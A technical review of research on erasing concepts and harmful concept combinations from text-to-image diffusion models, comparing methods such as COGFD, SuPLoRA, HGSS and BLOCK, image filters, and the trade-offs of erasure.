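Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tried to stop a model from combining two concepts while leaving each concept intact. They also argue that a model that has unlearned Superman might still assemble something like him from a man, blue tights and a red cape. In their examples, Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable Superman when the prompt mentioned a young man in blue tights. But it had presumably trained on pictures of Superman, so the mention of tights may have cued a stored character, as "videogame" and "plumber" cued Mario.

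Their method, COGFD, first collects different ways to express the same theme. One copy of GPT-4 lists phrases that mean the same as the target combination, more specific phrases, and the separate concepts it combines, and a second copy checks the list. For the theme of underage drinking, the first copy included young people drinking a "beverage", and the second narrowed this to alcoholic beverages. Without the correction, the erasure might also have covered images of a child with a glass of juice.

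COGFD then retrains the cross-attention weights. For a prompt p, let D(p) be the squared difference between the edited model's noise predictions and the original model's, summed over the early denoising steps. For a pair, the training minimises

α exp(−D(pair)) + (1 − α) exp(D(member 1) + D(member 2))

with α = 0.1. The first term shrinks as the edited model's response to the pair moves away from the original response. The second grows quickly if the response to either member changes. Nothing in the formula specifies what the model should draw instead of the pair.

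The early denoising steps matter because they determine the main structure of a picture, while later ones fill in details. When Nie and colleagues trained on the first quarter of the steps, the CLIP score for the target combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4. Training on the last quarter lowered it only to 31.0. The score for the separate concepts stayed close to its original 31.4, at 29.8 and 30.2 respectively.

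The clearest test of whether the individual concepts survived used harmless pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in the style of a sketch. The team edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the pair, then prompted the model for each concept in other combinations. After editing with COGFD, the classifier recognised the object in 93.7% of the pictures that should have shown it and the style in 92.2%, compared with 98.8% for each before editing. After ESD, the figures were 47.5% and 41.1%, so ESD had removed the pair largely by damaging both concepts.

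For testing, the team built HarmfulCmb, a dataset of ten themes with 100 unwanted combinations each. ChatGPT wrote the combinations, and people checked that Stable Diffusion drew what they described. For each theme, the team erased one combination and generated five images for each of the other 99. Human judges found fewer unwanted images with COGFD than with five earlier methods in all ten themes. Each edit started from only one of the 100 combinations, so this is good evidence that the list of related phrases widened the edit's scope.

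COGFD did much worse in TwoHamsters, which tested it and eight other methods on SDXL. The paper gives the number of pairs in this test as both four and ten, but the figure in its results table is ten. The table below shows five of the nine methods. KSCU is a newer erasure method that focuses on the most important denoising steps.

| Model | Both concepts drawn | Unsafe meaning avoided, all pictures | Unsafe meaning avoided, both drawn | Pair's own concepts retained | Other concepts retained |
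|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 81.3% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 66.9% | 39.9% | 14.9% | 93.3% | 71.9% |
| UCE | 65.7% | 38.6% | 10.8% | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| RECE | 71.5% | 32.4% | 6.9% | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| KSCU | 61.0% | 44.6% | 13.1% | 91.3% | 71.4% |
| COGFD | 69.6% | 37.6% | 11.8% | 95.4% | 74.5% |

None of the nine methods had a conditional defence rate above ESD's 14.9%, and all of them reduced retention of other concepts to between 67% and 78%. KSCU did best when all pictures were counted, with a rise of 22 percentage points in its defence rate, but a 20-point fall in the share of pictures with both concepts accounts for most of that improvement.

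The conditional rate isn't quite a fair measure of COGFD, which is meant to keep the two concepts out of the same picture. If it succeeded perfectly, there would be no pictures from which to calculate the rate. For a method with this aim, it makes more sense to measure how often both concepts still appear together and how well each survives alone. COGFD kept the separate concepts almost intact, as Nie and colleagues intended, but 70% of the pictures still showed both.

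The change of model probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Nie and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and methods developed on the older models often work less well on SDXL. For example, *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on hateful and other unsafe prompts, RECE lowered the toxicity score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.28 to 0.14, but that of SDXL only from 0.31 to 0.28. The two studies also scored pictures differently. Nie and colleagues counted a picture as a success even if the model had just failed to draw one of the concepts.

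The first version of the TwoHamsters study proposes that developers make the two concepts independent, so that P(A|B) ≈ P(A). This might stop a model from adding a slot machine to every picture of a child in an arcade, but it wouldn't help when a prompt asks for both concepts. If a model independently draws each requested concept 90% of the time, both will appear in 81% of pictures. Preventing the combination requires making the concepts exclude each other, which also prevents the model from drawing harmless pictures of the two together.

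### Filters trained on known pairs

A developer can instead check the generated images without changing the generator. Filters that look for nudity or gore don't help here, because the images contain neither. In TwoHamsters, Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of the unsafe combinations. LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained to judge unsafe images, caught 47%.

The best single filter caught 83%, but it needs the prompt and can't assess an image without one. Only about 8% of the test images were safe, so its precision was 96% even though it flagged about 35% of the safe ones, a rate implied by these figures and the reported accuracy.

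The team then trained two image filters on its own data and tested each first on new pictures of the pairs used in training, then on pairs left out of training.

| Filter | Unsafe pictures caught before training | After training, familiar pairs | After training, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21% | 91% | 68% |
| PerspectiveVision | 25% | 85% | 70% |

Training clearly helped even with new pairs, so the filters learned more than a list of the pairs they were trained on. But the new pairs can overlap with the training pairs. "Child" belongs to four of the 51 pairs and "flame" to another four, so learning to flag a child next to a wine bottle makes a filter more likely to flag a child in an arcade. Pairs whose concepts and theme were all absent from training would be a harder test.

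A filter can also succeed without considering the combination, by flagging every arcade. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found a similar shortcut in the related task of judging whether a request is dangerous in the scene shown in a photograph. On one benchmark, a classifier that saw a blank grey canvas instead of the photograph still ranked harmful examples above harmless ones at least 96% of the time. To address this, the paper proposes testing in groups of four, where each of two scenes is paired with each of two requests and only one combination is unsafe. A rule that considers only the scene, or only the request, can then rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. A similar test for the arcade filter could use pictures of a child and an adult, each in an arcade and in a library. A filter that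 looks only for arcades would wrongly flag the picture of the adult in the arcade.

Better training data can't cover every combination of concepts. A thousand everyday concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and TwoHamsters gives examples of harmful scenes that need three or four harmless things.

### Whether the meaning is in the picture

New pairs are difficult mainly because the harm often has no distinct appearance. TwoHamsters compared images in CLIP's embedding space and found that images of a combination tended to lie near or between images of its two concepts. They didn't form a separate unsafe group, and they weren't necessarily close to descriptions of explicit harm. Training a filter to recognize one insulting combination therefore helps very little with the next, which may depend on different history.

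How much the harm depends on the viewer's interpretation varies from pair to pair. A picture of someone drinking at the wheel shows a dangerous act, which a viewer can recognize with ordinary knowledge of alcohol and cars. Two of HarmfulCmb's themes put Muslims next to pork or alcohol. Such a picture could be an insult, a scene from a family comedy or a record of someone's dinner, and the image may be identical in all three cases. The arcade example falls in between because it depends both on what the machines are, which the picture may show, and on whether the viewer associates arcades with gambling or with family holidays.

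So for many pairs, the function U in the formal condition needs a second input, the viewer. In TwoHamsters, the viewers are the team members, who did all the manual labelling. Studies of larger groups suggest that the choice of viewer matters most for harm that depends on social meaning. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that diverse raters saw problems in images that reflected social biases but that expert raters had called safe. Raters disagreed less about sexual and violent images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Black raters tended to rate generated images as more harmful to themselves than White raters did. If one rater is picked at random from each group, the probability that the Black rater gives the higher score is 0.57 (0.5 would mean no difference). This gap is modest, and differences between groups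 were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

A filter with more general knowledge is more likely to interpret an unfamiliar combination correctly. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of images that are harmless individually but suggest something harmful as a series. Four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful sets. General-purpose models did much better. GPT-5.4 caught 76% and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe sets, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% but wrongly flagged 33%. Both models were used to help label the data, so these figures may overstate their accuracy.

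Lv and colleagues also trained a small open model on 2,294 labelled sets. In testing, it caught 92% of the harmful sets, up from 45% before training, with 10% false alarms. The test sets came from the same collection as the training sets, so this result is more comparable to the TwoHamsters result on familiar pairs than to the one on new pairs.

TIDIER, by Kaippilly Mana and colleagues, relies on people to keep its list of harmful combinations up to date. It stores 31 stereotypes as relations between a group, an action and an object. When a prompt matches one, the system rewrites the whole relation but keeps the mention of the group. The group's name alone doesn't trigger a rewrite. The system also collects possible additions for people to review, but it proposes a new pattern only if a separate classifier already rates the examples as harmful. If that classifier is as poor at recognising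 new combinations as the filters in TwoHamsters, many of those combinations will never reach a reviewer.

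## Erasing the components as well, and what that costs

If a model can build a zebra from a horse and stripes, preventing it from drawing zebras means erasing horses or stripes too, along with many pictures that nobody objects to. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem for Spiderman. A developer could retrain a generator without any copyrighted picture of him, but the remaining data might include people in Halloween costumes, and the model might generalise from what is left. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would probably work, but the model would lose far more than anyone intended. They see no obvious place to draw the line between these extremes.

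### Axioms and theorems

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe the dilemma in general terms, with language models in mind. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, the axioms are Ear, Eye, Tail, Big, Striped and Gallops. Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

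Even if a developer erases "tiger" perfectly, a user can define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can then reason about tigers as before because it has kept all the axioms. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Erasing an axiom would prevent it, but each of the five axioms behind "tiger" also supports "cat" or "zebra". A better erasure method can't fix this weakness, because even a model that had never learned about tigers would have it. Shumailov and colleagues argue this through examples, without experiments, and conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and responses.

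The argument applies less well to images. A definition only has to distinguish a tiger from other things, whereas a picture has to show the whole animal. "Big, striped and gallops" picks out the zebra in this example, but an image generator could satisfy it with a striped antelope. A language model can also apply a definition by reasoning, while an image generator must have learned to combine the parts visually. The parts may also depend on the whole, since a model may have learned about stripes partly from zebras.

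The experiments with filtered training data support the same conclusion. A learned embedding, the closest thing an image generator has to a definition in the prompt, could not get the model trained without art to reproduce van Gogh's style. The analogy works best for harmful combinations such as a child in an arcade, where the parts only have to appear together.

### Removing knowledge and suppressing pictures

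Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often call "unlearning". Removal eliminates the influence of particular training examples, which usually means retraining the model without them. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely by changing the trained model or adding something around it, such as a filter. ESD, UCE and most of the other methods in this report are suppression by this definition, even though they change the model's weights.

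Suppression can leave knowledge behind, and a model trained without a particular picture may still produce something similar. Bogen and colleagues showed the second problem by prompting CommonCanvas for Mickey Mouse, who appeared in its training data only in personal photographs. Those photographs did show him, so this isn't a clean case of recomposition, but it illustrates how hard it is to decide which pictures a removal should cover.

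The distinction between removal and suppression matters for primitives because removal works on examples, and the model learns "striped" from many different pictures. Removing it would mean discarding every photograph with a striped shirt or awning. Suppression can at least target the combination and leave its parts alone, as COGFD tries to do for pairs. Several methods from 2026 also try to erase a concept more selectively, though they differ in what they treat as its parts.

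### CoreUnlearn: erasing one component of a concept

*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) splits a concept into components and erases only the one that matters most. A small network learns to divide the concept's guidance into four parts that add up to the original.

To give each part a different role, the team computes the guidance again with different image noise, and once more with a slightly disturbed text embedding. It then swaps parts between the versions during training. For example, if a part is insensitive to image noise, the network should be able to take it from the version with different noise and still reconstruct the original. This produces parts that cover all four combinations of being sensitive or insensitive to image noise and to text changes.

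The team expects the concept to lie mainly in the part of the guidance that stays the same across images but changes with the text. It fine-tunes the cross-attention weights to move this part away from its original value while holding the other three parts in place. Training stops once the part has moved by 3% of the size of the whole guidance, or after 100 updates.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this approach reduced average recognition of ten erased objects from 90.5% to 9.4%, while recognition of the others fell only to 87.8%. UCE reduced recognition of the erased objects further, to 1.9%, but also lowered recognition of the others to 76.8%. The first approach also worked on Stable Diffusion 2, where recognition fell to 17.0% for the erased objects and stayed almost unchanged, at 90.4%, for the others.

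These components are not primitives in the sense used here, because none corresponds to stripes or a horse's body. The method therefore can't erase a zebra's stripes and keep the rest. The components may not be cleanly separated either, since erasing any one of the four suppressed the target to some extent. CoreUnlearn passed tests that used the target's name, but Zhao and colleagues call it a "shallower" erasure and acknowledge that adversarial prompts can defeat it. They didn't test descriptions of the target's parts. The objects they used to measure damage, such as churches and parachutes, have little in common, so the results don't show whether the model could still generate a horse after zebras were erased.

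### Erasing the subtypes and protecting the parent

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* protects what related targets have in common. The method, SuPLoRA, groups targets by their similarity in CLIP's embedding space and asks a language model to name each group's parent, such as "bird" for jays and macaws. Each group then gets one small add-on to the cross-attention weights W, made of two matrices A and B. For an input h, the layer now computes

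W h + A B h

The method fixes B so that it maps the main directions of the parent's embeddings to zero. B h is then close to zero for "bird", so the layer behaves as it did before. Training changes only A and weakens the attention for "macaw" as MACE does. Finally, the method merges the add-ons for all groups into one set of weights.

In the main test, SuPLoRA erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and explicit content together. A classifier then recognised the erased objects in 4.2% of images and 100 other objects in 65.0%. With MACE, the figures were 9.2% and 50.6%. SuPLoRA did better on both measures, but the 100 other objects were recognisable in 97% of the unedited model's images, so even SuPLoRA lost about a third of the recognisable images it was supposed to keep. The damage grows with the number of targets and can spread to unrelated subjects. After MACE had erased ten objects, the other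 objects were still recognisable in 92.9% of images, but this fell to 81.3% when it also erased ten celebrities.

By design, the erasure leaves intact what a macaw shares with birds in general. The prompt "a large parrot with red and blue feathers" might therefore still produce a macaw, but the main tests used only prompts of the form "a photo of the macaw". To check whether "bird" survived, the team measured how well the images matched that word. A picture of a jay, another erased concept, would count as a success, so this measure can't show whether keeping "bird" brings back its erased subtypes.

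### Removing the target from the prompt

HGSS, the method by Dai and colleagues that looks up subtypes in WordNet, builds on an earlier method called Semantic Surgery. Both subtract the target from the prompt's embeddings before generation:

c̃ = c − α Σ w_k [E(t_k) − E(∅)]

Here c is the original embedding of the prompt, E is the text encoder, ∅ is an empty prompt and α sets the strength of the edit. The words to remove are t_k, and w_k are their weights. HGSS chooses the words by looking for the target's name, then searching up to 12 steps through WordNet, and finally using CLIP similarity for words WordNet doesn't contain, such as brand names. It ignores very general ancestors such as "object", because otherwise cars and apples would count as related.

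HGSS then adjusts the embeddings at three points during the first 60% of the denoising steps. These adjustments tie each remaining adjective to its own noun, so that erasing a yellow car doesn't turn the tree next to it yellow. With Semantic Surgery, the second object took on the erased object's attribute in 82% of images. HGSS reduced this to 38%, close to the unedited model's 35%.

HGSS reduced how often erased broad classes reappeared from 30% to 10% of images, but Dai and colleagues didn't test descriptions that list a target's parts. If the target is a zebra, the rule for subtypes wouldn't remove "horse" from "a horse with black and white stripes", because WordNet lists horses as relatives of zebras, not subtypes. Lowering the similarity threshold might catch it, but could also remove horses from ordinary prompts about horses.

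It is also hard to tell how much HGSS damages a model's ability to generate other concepts. Objects that HGSS was not meant to erase appeared in only 30% of images on the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, but in 95% on UnlearnCanvas, which tests 20 objects and 50 artistic styles.

### Damage to the ability to combine things

A model can also fail to recompose a target because the edit has damaged its ability to combine anything. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage for 17 erasures of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows scores from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that tests combinations, where higher is better. "Target suppressed" is the share of 200 ordinary prompts for the target that no longer produced it. ACE and EraseDiff are two other erasure methods.

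| Model | Target suppressed | Colour | Texture | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.449 |
| SPM | 59% | 0.345 | 0.372 | 0.125 | 0.448 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.433 | 0.080 | 0.455 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.420 | 0.092 | 0.430 |
| Receler | 95% | 0.289 | 0.343 | 0.090 | 0.433 |
| ESD | 93% | 0.260 | 0.342 | 0.086 | 0.405 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.358 |
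| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.171 | 0.213 | 0.052 | 0.225 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.043 |

Across all 17 erasures, the scores fell by an average of 29% for colour, 26% for texture, 41% for position in the picture and 23% for counting. A few methods that ruined the model, such as EraseDiff, make these average falls larger. The median falls were 15%, 14%, 31% and 5%, in the same order. The unedited model was already bad at positions, so the large percentage fall there is a small absolute change.

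A second benchmark, GenEval, gives clearer evidence that the editing harms combinations more than single objects. The model edited with AdvUnlearn drew a single object correctly 93% of the time, the same as before editing, but its accuracy with two objects fell from 35% to 20%. Its colour accuracy fell by only 8% on GenEval, whose colour prompts name one object, but by 52% on T2I-CompBench++. The model can apparently still produce colours but assigns them less reliably when there are several objects. A striped horse is a single object with an unusual texture, so the editing may affect it less than these averages suggest.

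Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure conflicts with the ability to combine concepts. ACE is an exception in their data, since it suppressed the target almost completely and kept the same average score as the unedited model. But they measured suppression with ordinary prompts, so ACE may have left much of the model's knowledge of the target in place. Erasing nudity could also have different side effects from erasing a zebra, because it may affect how the model draws people in general.

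Before testing an edited model for recomposition, a researcher would need to check that it can still draw other unusual combinations, such as a spotted car.

### Damage to things that appear with the target

Erasing a concept can also affect things that often appear alongside it but aren't part of it. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one such related concept for each of three erasure targets: fresh water for tench, stars for van Gogh's style and people for nudity. They prompted each edited model for the related concept, then used CLIP to compare each image with that concept's name and 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of images that CLIP matched most closely to the right name.

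Erasing tench lowered the model's score for fresh water from 0.95 to 0.83 with ESD, 0.66 with AdvUnlearn and 0.62 with STEREO, which also harms unrelated concepts. The score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with UCE, 0.31 with STEREO and 0.05 with MACE. Some of these losses barely changed standard measures of overall image quality.

The scores agreed closely with human counts of the related concepts in the images (correlation 0.905), but they are less stable than Kim and colleagues suggest. They used SigLIP, another network that matches images with text, to repeat the test for people, and reported that the methods kept the same order. But in their published figures, AdvUnlearn's score rises from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest of all, while ESD's falls from 0.89 to 0.23. The AdvUnlearn figure may be a misprint, but the drop for ESD suggests that moderate differences between methods shouldn't be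 given much weight.

Their own method, ReCARE, is designed to prevent this damage. It collects the words that CLIP most often matches with pictures of the target, then discards any that are too close to the target or unrelated to it. Training uses the remaining words to specify what the model should preserve, and learned embeddings like STEREO's to specify what it should erase. After erasing tench, ReCARE scored 0.97 for fresh water, and textual inversion brought the fish back in 0.4% of images, compared with 3.6% for STEREO and 94.8% for ESD. So a thorough erasure doesn't have to destroy the target's usual surroundings. However, Kim and colleagues protected those surroundings rather than the target's parts, and they didn't test whether a description such as "a greenish freshwater fish with small scales" would recover a tench.

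### Whether the results apply to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and not all the methods transfer to other models. Grebe and colleagues left Receler and STEREO out of their comparison because the methods or their available code didn't work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. *Differential Vector Erasure* describes Semantic Surgery, which HGSS depends on, as difficult to transfer to FLUX, which uses two text encoders. But *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) suppressed targets in FLUX by replacing only its CLIP encoder with an edited one, though another method that edits the encoder had little effect on FLUX.

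Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, introduce BLOCK, a method designed for newer models. In these models, information from the prompt passes through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with one that represents each token by a long list of features, only 32 of which can be active at a time. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that the concept's name activates and changes their output to what an empty prompt would produce.

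The team compared BLOCK with UCE on objects. It also tested Infinity, a generator that builds a picture from tokens at increasing resolution instead of removing noise.

| Model | UCE: target absent | UCE: other objects kept | BLOCK: target absent | BLOCK: other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84% | 82% | 68% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | 87% | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| Infinity-2B | 72% | 69% | 91% | 85% |
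| Infinity-8B | 75% | 69% | 90% | 96% |

Simple name-based erasure of objects therefore carries over to newer models, with uneven success. However, the unedited FLUX model produced a recognisable style in only 31.8% of images, so an edit that did nothing would score 68.2% for style erasure. UCE scored 67.4%, which suggests that it had essentially no effect on styles, while BLOCK scored 88.6%.

Some of the usual measurements don't work on the newer models either. UnlearnCanvas includes a style classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it recognised the style in only 2% to 6% of images from the unedited newer models. Almost every style would therefore look erased before anyone had changed the model. Kumar and colleagues replaced the classifier with a vision-language model, which agreed with human raters on 94% of the images where the raters agreed with each other.

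BLOCK also made automated prompt attacks less successful. One attack worked in 58% of cases on the unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5, 43% after UCE and 25% after BLOCK. But none of these tests used prompts that describe a target by listing its parts. A description such as "a horse with black and white stripes" would activate at least partly different features from "zebra". Newer models follow complicated prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they are probably better at recomposition, which would make the dilemma harder to avoid.

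### Checking the finished picture

Instead of choosing which components to erase, a developer can check each picture before the user sees it. A checker that recognises zebras can block a picture of one whether the model retained the concept, assembled it from components or generated it in response to "African wildlife". For the prompt "flower", a checker that recognises roses can block a rose and allow a tulip.

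Bogen and colleagues point out that a checker for Spiderman has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him even if the generator doesn't. That is fine for someone who only wants to prevent the pictures, but not for someone who wants the information gone. Bogen and colleagues also note that no formula can decide when two pictures are similar enough to infringe copyright, and that a checker built around one image of Mickey Mouse may miss another. The old style classifier failed on newer models, which shows that developers need to retest a checker whenever they change the generator.

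Erasure and checking work better together than either does alone. Suppose an edited model draws a zebra in 20% of images from a description, and a checker catches 95% of those zebras. The user then sees a zebra in only 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one zebra, so limiting repeated attempts also helps.

This protection depends on the developer running the system. Someone who has the weights can leave out the checker, just as they can leave out HGSS. Kumar and colleagues present BLOCK as a solution because it replaces a layer the model needs and so can't just be deleted. But the original versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are public, and anyone can copy the original layer back from them. A developer who releases only the edited model can prevent this copying, but not the kind of brief retraining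 that restored other erased objects.
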